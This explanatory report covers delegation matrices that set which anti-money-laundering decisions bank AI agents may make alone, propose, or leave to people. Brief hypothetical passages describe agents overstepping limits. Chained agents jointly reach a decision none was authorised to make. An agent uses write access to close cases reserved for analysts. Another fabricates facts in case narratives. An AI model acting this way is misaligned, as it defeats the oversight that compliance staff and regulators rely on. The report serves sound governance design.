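# Which Financial Crime Decisions Banks Let AI Agents Make Alone

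## Financial crime alerts and the decisions they lead to

Banks must by law monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, terrorist financing and other crime, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In the United States this duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and most other countries have similar laws. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study begun in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, found that the 19 large US banks it covered employed over 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion on it.

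Much of that effort goes into resolving alerts, the flags that monitoring and screening systems raise. Some banks now give part of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as databases and case-management software. Resolving an alert takes a series of determinations, meaning decisions that settle something about an alert, a case or a customer. A bank that uses agents has to write down which determinations an agent may make alone, which it may only propose, and which a person must make. The table that records this is called a delegation matrix, and its rows are the determinations that follow.

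### One alert, from the rule to the report

US banks must file a report whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Some people split their deposits to stay under that amount, which is a crime called structuring. Banks use software rules to look for this pattern. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives the example of a filter for cash transactions of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. If a restaurant owner makes ten such deposits in two weeks, the software places an alert in a queue.

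An analyst makes the first judgement about the alert in the first-level review, or Level 1, which The Paypers (2026), a payments news outlet, describes as initial triage. The analyst looks at the deposits, the customer's past behaviour and what the customer declared when opening the account. Davenport and Miller (2022), in a book chapter on the Singaporean bank DBS, report that analysts there often used to spend two hours or more on one alert, with the relevant data spread across some sixty systems. If the restaurant has just entered its busy season and took in similar sums a year ago, the analyst will probably find nothing suspicious and end the review, which is called a closure. If the deposits do not fit the business, the analyst passes the alert to a more thorough review, which is called an escalation.

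In second-level review, or Level 2, an investigator reads the fuller customer file, traces the money to other accounts, searches news archives and writes up a conclusion, usually with a recommendation on whether to report. The time this takes varies widely by case. In GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study of 11 banks by the audit office of the US Congress, one small bank needed about 80 hours for each of two reports on possible fraud involving older customers, while another spent under two hours on each of its structuring cases. Across the banks, monitoring and investigating accounted for about 83 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, and completing and filing the reports for about 7 percent.

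The findings then go to whoever has the authority to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), called an STR in some countries. This is the confidential report that a bank sends to the authorities when it suspects financial crime. In US banks the decision maker may be one person or a committee. For most transactions of $5,000 or more, the bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that something is wrong; it does not have to establish that a crime took place. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, stated jointly with the banking regulators that cash deposits near the $10,000 line do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must have some reason to suspect that the customer, in this case the restaurant owner, meant to avoid the reporting rule. FFIEC calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment".

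A US bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The period starts when a review gives the bank reason to suspect, not when the software raises the alert, although regulators expect the review to finish within a reasonable time. The FFIEC long told banks to document decisions not to file, but FinCEN clarified in October 2025 that US rules do not require this, and that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to do so.

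After filing a SAR, the bank may hold payments, restrict the account or end the relationship. Each of these is an adverse outcome, meaning a decision that harms the customer if it is wrong. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for closing an account with repeated SARs and to involve senior management and legal staff. Police or prosecutors sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it, but the decision remains with the bank.

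The same teams also handle sanctions-screening alerts, which arise when a name in a payment or a customer file resembles a name on a government list. The analyst's main task is to establish whether this is the listed person or somebody with a similar name. The payment often waits in the meantime, and if the match is true, the bank has a legal duty to block or reject it. True matches are very rare. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute study reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004 percent when they screened payments and customers, and some found no true customer matches.

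A customer review may start without a suspicious transaction. Staff collect information about who the customer is, who owns the business and what activity to expect, and the bank then assigns a risk rating that sets how closely it will monitor the account. In testimony to Congress titled *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (Court, 2026), the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel complained that a "high risk" label brings so much compliance work that the bank generally cannot afford to keep the customer.

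### Why analysts close most alerts

The usual figure is that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false positives. The Paypers repeats it in an article about a software vendor's product launch, dating it to 2023 and attributing it to the research firm Datos Insights. Davenport and Miller give a higher figure, up to 98 percent, for rule-based systems at DBS and most other banks. Counts from banks also show that few alerts lead to a SAR. One community bank in the GAO study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs, or about 0.1 percent of the alerts. The 19 large banks that the Bank Policy Institute surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about 4 percent. That last ratio is rough, since one report can cover several alerts.

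Part of the explanation is that rules flag ordinary events such as inheritances, house sales and gifts, because the sums do not fit the account's history. The other part is incentives. Court told Congress that banks over-report because they face penalties for accidental omissions, and the same fear gives them reason to set their monitoring rules wide. He was speaking for the banks, but FFIEC's instructions to examiners support the general picture. They direct examiners to check that a bank has not set its alert volume solely to suit the staff it has, so a bank with too few analysts cannot simply narrow its rules.

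The term "false positive" has two meanings. Court uses it as most readers would, for legitimate activity that a bank mistakes for suspicious activity. The people who calculate false-positive rates generally count alerts that the bank did not report, whether or not anyone proved the customer innocent. For example, DataRobot's *Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Alert Scoring*, documentation from a machine-learning vendor, gives a false-positive rate of 90 percent because 1,436 of 1,600 alerts did not lead to a SAR. (A statistician would call that a false discovery rate, since the denominator is alerts and not innocent transactions.)

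Banks seldom learn whether they were right to file a report or close an alert. They don't have to confirm the underlying crime, and among the banks in a Bank Policy Institute study that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports (SARs). Closed alerts normally aren't shared with anyone outside the bank, so if an alert should have been escalated or reported, the mistake can go unnoticed for years. When a vendor claims to have cut false positives without losing any suspicious cases, that claim is usually measured against analysts' past decisions, including their mistakes.

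### Secrecy and tipping off

A bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them. In the United States, according to FFIEC, the ban covers the SAR itself and any information that would reveal whether one exists. In the UK, the offence is called tipping off. Under section 333A of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, a person in a regulated business who discloses a report or a money-laundering investigation, in a way likely to prejudice an investigation, faces up to two years in prison. According to the law firm commentary Mishcon de Reya's *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026), that case is the first reported one to examine the elements of the offence.

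Banks must keep reports secret from the customers they concern, and this affects the whole workflow. An analyst can ask the restaurant owner ordinary questions about the source of the cash but must not hint at a report, and a bank that later closes the account often cannot give its real reason. US and UK rules forbid banks from telling customers that they are under investigation, although Davenport and Miller describe the danger of a mistaken report as innocent customers being told exactly that. An innocent customer is more likely to have a payment blocked or an account closed without explanation, and so has little chance to correct the error. The same rules restrict what an AI agent can write to customers or in notes that branch staff will read.

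### What an agent does inside an investigation

Banks used machine learning on alerts well before language models. The DBS system that Davenport and Miller describe learned from past alerts and their outcomes, gave each new alert a probability score, and sorted the queue into higher, medium and lower risk. Analysts reviewed the higher- and medium-risk alerts immediately and left the lower-risk ones for later. A companion system gathered the data onto one screen. With all the new tools, analysts resolved about a third more cases in the same time. The score changed the order of the work and gave analysts a hint, but they still had to review the evidence and reach a conclusion.

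An agent can investigate the restaurant alert itself. It can retrieve the flagged deposits and last year's, look up the declared business and expected activity, search for news about the owner, compare what it finds, and write a summary with a proposed outcome. The agent that the banking-software company FIS put on general sale in the United States in October 2026 works roughly like this. According to The Paypers, FIS designed it to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting line, and to link each statement in its summary to a source record. Having an agent gather the data could save analysts considerable time if, as the vendor AnChain.AI estimates, they spend 40 to 60 percent of investigation time assembling it before any analysis begins.

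McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* distinguishes agents from two earlier kinds of tool: analytical AI, which scores and detects anomalies, and generative AI, which drafts and summarises text for a human investigator. McKinsey estimates that those two raise productivity by 15 to 20 percent, and that agents that handle the work from alert to case closure raise it by 200 to 2,000 percent. Both figures come from its experience with clients, and it publishes no measurements to support them. The tenfold range also suggests that the gain depends on what a bank lets the agents do.

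That dependence matters for delegation. Banks could always close every alert below a certain score, but someone had to choose the cut-off, and the score came without written reasons for closing the alert. An agent's output is written as a finished decision, with reasons. Whether that decision takes effect or remains a proposal can depend simply on whether the bank has given the agent permission to change a case's status. The written reasons also introduce a new kind of error, because a language model can write a fluent justification based on a fact it made up.

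### How far banks have got

The most detailed adoption figures come from Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), an online survey of compliance, risk and technology staff at 125 institutions, of which 44 percent were traditional banks, 28 percent credit unions and other mutuals, and 28 percent digital banks. The report carries the web address of Hawk, which sells anti-money-laundering software, so its favorable claims about AI warrant some skepticism.

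Even so, adoption was modest. Just over 20 percent of institutions had AI of any kind in regular operation for money-laundering monitoring, including 5 percent that used it at scale. Across all uses of AI, 48 percent of respondents said their organisation was still testing or piloting. Agents were less common than older techniques. Institutions used them most in case management and investigations, at 21 percent, and only 4 percent used them in regulatory reporting. Since so many institutions were at the pilot stage, some of that 21 percent must be trials. The survey predates the 2026 product launches, and 84 percent of respondents planned to spend more on agents over the next two to three years, so use in late 2026 is probably higher, though it is unclear by how much.

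### Limits by grade

Banks limited who could make which decisions before they used AI. Typically, a first-level analyst can close a routine alert but not decide whether to file a SAR. A second-level investigator can recommend filing one, but only a designated officer or committee can approve it. The FFIEC expects written procedures to name the person or department responsible for each stage. It also expects the compliance officer or senior management to approve changes to the monitoring rules, because a careless change affects every future alert.

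Mistakes differ in how much harm they do and how easily anyone can undo them. A needless escalation wastes an investigator's afternoon. Wrongly closing an alert may let a launderer carry on, and wrongly closing an account can leave a family or a business without a bank. It makes sense to give junior staff the decisions they see hundreds of times and to send the rare ones, where a mistake could do serious damage, to people with more experience.

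Defining who has authority to decide also helps banks defend their decisions to examiners. Because the SAR decision is subjective, examiners concentrate on the process. FFIEC tells them not to criticise a bank for failing to file if it followed an established decision process, unless the failure is significant or shows bad faith. A bank that can show that the person with authority made the decision is therefore in a much better position than one that can only argue that the decision was right. An agent that closes or escalates alerts also needs defined authority, with more explicit limits than a junior analyst's, because the analyst can at least be expected to ask a supervisor when a case feels wrong.

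## What a delegation matrix for compliance agents contains

A delegation matrix has a row for each determination and a column for each decision-rights tier, or level of authority an agent may hold. Three tiers are enough for a simple version, from left to right: the agent acts alone, the agent proposes and a person decides, and a person decides without a proposal. Each cell lists the conditions under which its tier applies. For the restaurant owner's cash deposits, the row would be "close a structuring alert", and the cell under "agent acts alone" might contain "retail customer, low risk rating, less than $15,000 in total, US account". An alert that fails any of those conditions moves at least one column to the right.

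Alert type is a condition because a bank may have thousands of past structuring alerts to check an agent's decisions against, but only a handful that involve trade-based laundering (moving money through false invoices for goods). The risk rating reflects what the bank already knows about the customer. A cap on the amount limits how much one mistake can cost, and jurisdiction matters because reporting and secrecy rules differ between countries.

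Each row also needs an owner, a named person or post responsible for the decision, whether an agent or an analyst makes it. Assigning one is difficult. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, argued in a response to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors the financial system, that the teams for model risk, cyber, data, conduct and suppliers each see one component of an agent and none is responsible for the authority of the whole system. The company was promoting its own proposal, but the problem is plausible. For example, an agent might close the restaurant alert because a data feed dropped last year's deposits. The model team tested the model and the IT team runs the feed, but neither team decided that the agent could close alerts.

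The last entry is the fallback for when the agent cannot continue, for example because records are missing or it has no authority over that type of alert. A structuring alert can usually go back to an analyst's queue, but a sanctions alert left there delays somebody's payment, so the bank has to decide who picks it up and how soon.

Consultancies give similar lists but don't fill them in. Deloitte's *Agentic AI in Banking* advises banks to design the whole process first, including its owners, escalation paths and boundaries between people and machines, and then use that design to set permitted actions and prohibited uses. Deloitte says some banks build the agent first and add the controls later, but it cites only its own experience and gives no figures.

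### Choosing the rows

According to The Paypers, financial crime work follows a common pattern of gathering data, analysing it, making a decision and producing an output. Some banks add a Level 3 to the two levels of review, where investigators make the final decision after a deeper inquiry. A bank that wrote one row for "alert review" would therefore grant several powers at once. Closing at Level 1 and closing at Level 2 should have separate rows, because someone has already found a Level 2 case worth a second look. Closing and escalating also need separate rows, since a bank may want to let an agent do one but not the other.

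Some firms don't separate Levels 1 and 2 and let a machine-learning model close obvious false positives. At those firms, a row for automatic closure would describe work that software already did before agents arrived.

### Where the tiers come from

The idea of grading automation comes from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They proposed ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine performing the entire task without help or direction. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and the levels were a response to that.

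A single scale works poorly for alerts, because an agent might do all of the reading and none of the deciding. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level separately for each stage. These stages are nearly the same as the four steps that The Paypers gives for financial crime work, and they are why a delegation matrix has rows instead of a single number for each agent.

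Critics complained that the 1978 levels gave designers no guidance, but according to the textbook, they were never meant to. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The tiers in the newer schemes below also only describe how much authority an agent has, so a bank still has to work out how much to give it.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) seems to contain the fullest scheme published so far. It is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026. Hsu used to run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, and now works with MLCommons, the non-profit behind the draft. An Agent Reliability Profile is a short document about one agent as set up by one institution. It contains a claim that the agent works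 reliably within stated limits, and no claim about anything outside them.

The authors write the limits of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier. O is the operating domain, the context the agent is meant for. A⁺ is the set of action types the agent may take, and A⁻ is the set it may not. C is the control envelope, which covers approvals, access limits, logs and other safeguards. The Profile adds pass-or-fail conditions, an expiry date and evidence for the claim.

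Hsu and colleagues adapted the tiers from those for self-driving cars. They define each tier partly by what the agent does and partly by who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | Nobody needs to; the person is already doing it | Drafting a summary of an earnings call |
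| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one by one | The person, continuously | Drafting one email to a client |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person's approval for each material action | The person, continuously | Filling in a loan application and pausing before each write to a system |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a defined hazard comes up | The person, after the agent asks | Closing low-scoring trade-surveillance alerts |
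| T4 | Acts within strict limits without approval at the time | The system moves to a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Approving or declining card payments in milliseconds |
| U | Unprofiled: the limits or the fallback are unspecified | Undefined | None |

T2 roughly matches a recommend-only tier, in which the agent proposes an outcome and a person decides every alert. A closing tier, in which the agent closes defined types of low-risk alert without prior approval, falls under T3 or T4 depending on the fallback. Hsu and colleagues point out that a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that relies on an inattentive person to take over.

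If a bank leaves the fallback cell empty when filling in a matrix, the agent would get status U. According to the paper, the bank must then fix the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk. The paper also says the tier should reflect what happens in practice, so an agent whose proposals analysts approve by reflex counts as T3 even if its settings require approval.

Most of the conditions in a matrix cell come from the agent's operating domain, which covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The paper lists 52 candidate use cases, ten of them in financial crime and compliance, and separates alerts about structuring and rapid movement of funds from alerts about terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, trade-based laundering and shell companies. The agent is supposed to recognise when it has left its domain and then stop, refuse or escalate.

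The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo.

| Class | Type of action | Examples from the draft | How easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read | Query transactions, read case files | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse | Score, reconcile | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Narratives, emails, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Recommended outcomes, escalations, priorities | Fully reversible |
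| A5 | Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer-record updates | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Notify a customer, contact a third party | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card | Partially reversible |
| A9 | Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | File a suspicious activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect |
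| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds risk |
| A12 | Delegate | Create sub-agents, pass on credentials | Extends what the agent can do |

The order is not strict, since a payment hold comes after a customer message in the list but is easier to undo. Still, the classes separate escalating (A4) from closing a case (A6). This difference matters for compliance agents because a bank can reopen a wrongly closed case only if somebody notices the mistake.

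The examples for the twelve classes include neither ending a customer relationship nor changing a customer's risk rating, both determinations from the previous section. A new rating might count as a customer-record update in A5, which the draft lists as reversible. But a customer labelled "high risk" can lose the account, as Court complained, and changing the database entry back may not restore it. Hsu and colleagues attach extra labels to the tier, including one for the effect on customers and markets, which a bank would need to use here.

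### The alert-triage example, line by line

An appendix to the draft contains a worked example of an agent that reviews retail money-laundering alerts. The example is labeled as illustrative and does not describe an agent at any real bank. It places the agent at T2. The agent works an alert from start to finish and recommends an outcome with reasons, but an analyst must approve before anything happens to the case.

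The domain is retail transaction-monitoring alerts about structuring and rapid movement of funds. It includes the case-management system, transaction histories, customer profiles, screening data, the bank's guides to known laundering patterns and its standard for filing reports. The restaurant alert would fit if the bank treats a small restaurant as a retail customer. A bank would have to settle details like this before switching the agent on.

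The agent is allowed to read case data, query transaction history, look up policy and guidance, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome. These actions correspond to classes A1 to A4. The agent has read-only access to customer data, and the system records the evidence the agent uses.

The prohibited actions are filing a report, closing a case or otherwise deciding its outcome, notifying a customer, freezing an account, contacting a third party and sharing customer data outside the case. Most of these are adverse to the customer or could tip them off. Closing a case is the exception, since closing one wrongly usually doesn't harm the customer.

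Writing case notes, which is class A5, appears on neither list. Under a rule elsewhere in the draft, a Profile's claim fails if the agent's access rights allow any class outside A⁺. On a strict reading, this agent could draft a narrative but not save it to the case file, so an analyst would have to paste it in. That may be deliberate, but many banks would probably want the agent to save its own notes and would have to add A5 to the permitted set.

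The example has four floors, which are conditions that must be met however good the other results are. The agent must not attempt a prohibited decision, filing or customer contact, and even an attempt that the software blocks counts as a failure. It must not make up facts in a narrative, which in the example is the hard safety floor for this domain. It must recognise the edge of its domain more often than a minimum rate, which the example does not specify. The bank must also have verified how the agent handles customer data.

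The claim does not cover trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell structures, other jurisdictions or any configuration with looser safeguards. A bank would need a separate assessment to use the same agent in any of these cases. The claim expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools, alert types or controls change materially.

The agent's tier is debatable. It only reads and suggests, which fits Hsu and colleagues' definition of T0, but it also works through a multi-step task that an analyst approves at the end, which is closer to T2. Hsu and colleagues list whether different reviewers would classify agents consistently as an open research question. The first test they propose for the whole scheme is whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words.

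The draft's T3 example is an agent for trade surveillance, the monitoring of trading for market abuse. The agent closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons and escalates any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. Unlike the agent in the alert-triage example, it is allowed to close cases, and a person gets involved only when it hands something over. Hsu and colleagues warn that the risk lies in this handoff. If the agent fails to recognise that a pattern is unknown, it will not escalate the alert. This example is also an illustration. It takes up one cell of a table and has no score cut-off, list of prohibited actions or floors, so a bank could not copy it as it stands.

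### A vendor's ladder for each queue

Perelman (2026), in *Progressive autonomy*, describes a simpler scheme from Unit21, a company that sells software for fraud and money-laundering teams. She is its product marketing lead, so this is a description of how a product works and not an independent standard. Unit21's customers set one of five levels for each queue of alerts:

- L1: the AI is off and the analyst does everything.
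- L2: the agent reviews an alert only when an analyst asks it to.
- L3: the agent reviews every alert as it arrives and prepares the evidence and a summary, and the analyst decides.
- L4: the agent also recommends closing or escalating, and the analyst approves or overrides.
- L5: the agent closes defined low-risk types of alert itself, and a person checks a random sample afterwards.

It makes sense to set the level by queue. In Perelman's example, a team uses L4 for a familiar alert type with years of past decisions, and L2 for a newer one. She also separates an agent's authority from its ability, since a capable agent may stay at a low level for months while the team checks its work. The Profile gives each deployment a single tier, so a bank with the same arrangement would presumably need two Profiles.

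Perelman writes that every level of the ladder above L1 keeps a person in the loop somewhere, but at L5 that person reviews only a sample of alerts, after the agent has closed them. She gives no fallback for an agent that is unsure, so L5 could be T3 or T4 in the Profile's terms. The levels also cover only alert review. She discusses reports to the authorities separately, with a person reviewing each draft, and does not mention account restrictions.

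The levels also omit an option between L4 and L5. At L4 the analyst must approve both closures and escalations, and at L5 the agent may close some alerts alone. No level provides for an escalation-only design, in which the agent escalates alone and a person makes every closure. A bank can only move up or down the ladder, but under the Profile it can permit escalation and prohibit closing in the same deployment.

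### A sample matrix

No bank appears to have published its delegation matrix as of October 2026, though banks and their suppliers have disclosed fragments. Every output of the FIS agent is a recommendation, and no case closes until an analyst confirms it, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The matrix of a bank using the product as described would therefore assign case closure to an analyst. Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, Hans-Georg Beyer, said that "all judgments remain with our team" in a McKinsey report covered in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. It is unclear whether the bank counts setting an alert's priority as a judgment.

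Starling, a British bank, has an agent that investigates a transaction-monitoring alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) notes that the extent of human review is not public. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the agent's decision takes effect without review or waits for an analyst's review. A delegation matrix puts these two cases in different columns.

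The table below shows an example matrix for an imaginary US retail bank. Its conditions and amounts are made up, and it is not a recommendation. The first row is a step rather than a determination, but it is included because reading customer records also requires permission.

| Row | Agent acts alone | Agent proposes, person decides | Person only | Owner | If the agent cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
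| Gather records for an alert | Retail customers, records linked to the alert | None | Accounts of bank staff | Head of Level 1 | Analyst gathers the records |
| Close a structuring alert at Level 1 | Low-risk US customer, under $15,000 in total, no earlier SAR | Other low- and medium-risk US customers | High-risk customers, foreign accounts, bank staff | Head of Level 1 | Alert returns to the analysts' queue, marked "not reviewed" |
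| Escalate a structuring alert to Level 2 | All retail customers except bank staff | None | Bank staff | Head of Level 1 | Analyst decides whether to escalate |
| Close a case at Level 2 | None | Structuring cases under $50,000 | All other cases | Head of investigations | Investigator takes over the case |
| Clear a name match on a customer file | Birth date and nationality both differ from the listed person's | Only one of them differs, or one is missing | Both match | Head of sanctions | Sanctions analyst reviews the match |
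| Clear a name match on a waiting payment | None | Under $50,000 | $50,000 or more | Head of sanctions | Payment stays on hold; duty analyst reviews it within an hour |
| Hold a payment on suspicion of laundering | None | Under $50,000 | $50,000 or more | Head of investigations | Duty investigator decides |
| Raise a customer's risk rating | None | Low to medium | Medium to high | Head of customer due diligence | Rating stays the same until an analyst reviews it |
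| Decide whether to file a SAR | None | None | All cases | Compliance officer | Investigator prepares the file without the agent |
| Close a customer's account | None | None | All customers | Compliance officer, with legal staff | Investigator prepares the file without the agent |

The determinations in the last two rows are reserved, meaning that law or bank policy requires a person to make them. The agent may still gather records for these cases under the first row.

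Suppose the restaurant owner is a low-risk customer. The deposits total $30,000, which is over the limit for the agent to close the alert alone, so it can propose a closure and an analyst decides. If the agent finds that the deposits don't fit the business, it may escalate the alert without asking. If it cannot retrieve last year's deposits, the alert goes back to the queue marked "not reviewed" so that an analyst doesn't mistake the unfinished review for one that found nothing suspicious.

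This table gives the agent much more freedom to escalate alerts than to close them, and that choice needs its own justification. A real bank would also have to add a row for asking the customer a question and specify whether the $15,000 covers a single alert or all of the customer's recent alerts. If it covers a single alert, the agent could close three smaller alerts on the same customer without any person seeing the total.

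### Where such tables break

The most common fault is probably a vague row. In "Resolve low-risk alerts", for example, "low-risk" could refer to the alert's score, the customer's rating or the type of crime, and "resolve" could include escalating. The Profile's class A4 has a milder version of this problem because it groups recommendations with escalations. A recommendation waits for somebody to accept it, while an escalation can move the alert straight into an investigator's queue, so a bank that grants "A4" has not settled whether its agent may escalate alone. A practical remedy is to define every condition using a field that already exists in the case system, since software cannot check a condition that has no field.

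Several agents working together can also do something that the bank authorized none of them to do. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. In compliance, the problem could be harder to spot. Suppose one agent may change the cash deposits the bank expects from a business, and another may close alerts when deposits match the customer's profile. When a restaurant deposits $30,000, the first agent updates its expected activity, and the second closes the alert because the deposits now match. Each agent stays within its own row of the matrix, but together they have decided that the deposits are normal, which the bank may have wanted an analyst to decide. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording the combined action as a separate permission and testing the whole system together. To do that, the bank has to know which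 agents pass information to each other.

Another mistake is to give a tier to a product. What an agent can do depends on how each bank has set it up, even if the vendor describes it as recommend-only. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach the tier to a deployment, which they identify by the model version, the software around it, the tools, the access rights, the environment, the accountable owner and when the configuration applied. Two banks might buy the same agent, and one might give it read-only access while the other lets it write to the case system so that it can save notes. At the second bank, that access also lets the agent change the field that marks a case as closed. The bank's matrix may still have "agent proposes" in the closure row, although nothing in the software stops the agent from closing a case.

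Large banks face this problem at a different scale because their staff can build agents themselves. According to Hsu and colleagues, BNY, a large US custody bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. A single row for the platform would be too broad to restrict anything, and a separate matrix for every agent would be out of date almost immediately. Hsu and colleagues propose a ceiling for the platform, consisting of a highest tier and a list of available actions that no agent built on it can exceed. A compliance team could then write its own matrix below that ceiling. If the ceiling fails, though, the limits of every agent that depends on it are in doubt at once.

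## The case for letting agents act alone in one direction only

In the sample matrix, the agent may escalate almost any structuring alert alone but may close only small ones for low-risk customers. This is a form of asymmetric autonomy, meaning authority to act alone in one direction but not the other. People use the idea to defend two rules, one that protects customers from the bank's mistakes and one that protects the bank's ability to detect crime. These rules conflict over whether an agent may close an alert.

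### Two rules under one name

Under the customer-protecting rule, an agent may close an alert or approve an application alone, but a person must decide on every adverse outcome. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, propose a monitoring system that works this way, although it uses a scoring model rather than an agent. The model gives each transaction a score from 0 to 1. Nobody opens a case for a score below 0.10, while transactions scoring 0.95 or higher go quickly to the staff who decide whether to report them. The scores may guide an investigation but may never restrict an account automatically, and a person must review every adverse action. Nahimana and Gaba worry about unnecessary restrictions, bias against vulnerable groups and decisions that nobody can explain. They tested the model on synthetic data, and the cut-offs are illustrative.

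Under the detection-protecting rule, an agent can escalate an alert alone, but a person must make every closure, as in an escalation-only design. The reasoning is that missing a criminal is worse than inconveniencing an innocent customer. *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, a white paper from Sardine, which sells fraud and compliance software, argues that approving a sanctioned person carries far more legal and regulatory risk than refusing a legitimate one. Sardine's framework is stricter than the rule, because a compliance officer confirms every decision until the team trusts the agent with some lower-risk alerts.

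| Determination | Customer-protecting rule | Detection-protecting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate an alert | Agent may act alone | Agent may act alone |
| Close an alert | Agent may act alone | Person decides |
| Hold a payment or restrict an account | Person decides | Unsettled, though the reasoning favours letting the agent act |

A single product can include both rules. Zyphe's *AML Agentic Review Engine*, the vendor's product documentation, describes an agent that reviews matches against sanctions lists and similar sources. The agent has two active modes. In "Suggest" mode, its escalations take effect immediately, but a person must confirm each clearance. In "Auto-pilot" mode, it may also clear matches itself if they pass a set of fixed software checks. It has no tool for rejecting a customer in either mode. A compliance team can therefore change one setting to drop the rule that protects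 detection while keeping the one that protects customers, and it could truthfully call the agent asymmetric before and after the change. The sample triage agent that Hsu and colleagues describe follows both rules, since it may neither close a case nor freeze an account.

### What each mistake costs

The choice between the rules depends on four possible mistakes. A wrong closure closes an alert that should have gone to further investigation or led to a report. A needless escalation sends an alert about innocent activity for further review. A wrong restriction blocks a legitimate payment or account, and a late restriction comes after the money has gone.

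| Mistake | Who bears the cost | Who notices it | How easily the bank can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closure | Victims of the crime and the public; the bank, if examiners find a pattern | Often nobody | Reopening the alert is easy, but the money may be out of reach |
| Needless escalation | The bank, in investigators' time; the customer, if questions or a report follow | The investigator who closes the case | The case closes, but the hours are gone and a filed report stays on record |
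| Wrong restriction | The customer, and anyone waiting for the customer's money | The customer, at once, often without learning the reason | Quickly for a short hold; perhaps never for a closed account |
| Late restriction | The victim, and sometimes the bank | The victim or the bank, usually afterwards | Rarely, once the money has left |

Most of the entries are judgements, because few sources measure these costs. The best figures are for staff time. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, from another compliance software vendor, estimates that a first-level review takes five to ten minutes and a review after escalation takes two to eight hours. On those estimates, a needless escalation takes at least twelve times as long as the first-level review that could have prevented it.

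The column on who notices probably gives the best argument for the detection-protecting rule. An investigator who gets twenty pointless escalations from an agent will complain, and the bank will adjust the agent to send fewer, but nobody complains when the agent wrongly closes twenty alerts. A bank that corrects only the mistakes it sees will therefore make its agent close more and more alerts. Penalties for missed reports discourage this, but they come years later, if at all, while investigators complain every week.

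### When closing without review is worth it

Expected cost gives a simple test for whether an agent should close an alert alone. Let p be the chance that the alert is reportable, M the cost of a wrong closure and R the cost of a human review. If the agent closes the alert alone, the expected cost is p × M. If a person reviews it and always gets it right, the cost is R. The agent should therefore close alone when

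pM < R, or equivalently p < R/M

Suppose a review costs $30 and a wrong closure costs $50,000 (both figures are invented). The break-even value of p, the probability that an alert is reportable, is then 30/50,000, or 0.06 percent. Among 10,000 alerts at that level, six would be reportable. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $300,000, and so would closing them all, because six of the closures would be wrong.

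This standard is hard to meet. At the community bank in the GAO study, about 0.13 percent of alerts led to a SAR, roughly twice the break-even. At the large banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey, the figure was about 4 percent, 67 times the break-even. None of these banks could let an agent close alerts at random, so the agent would have to select alerts with a much lower p than the whole queue.

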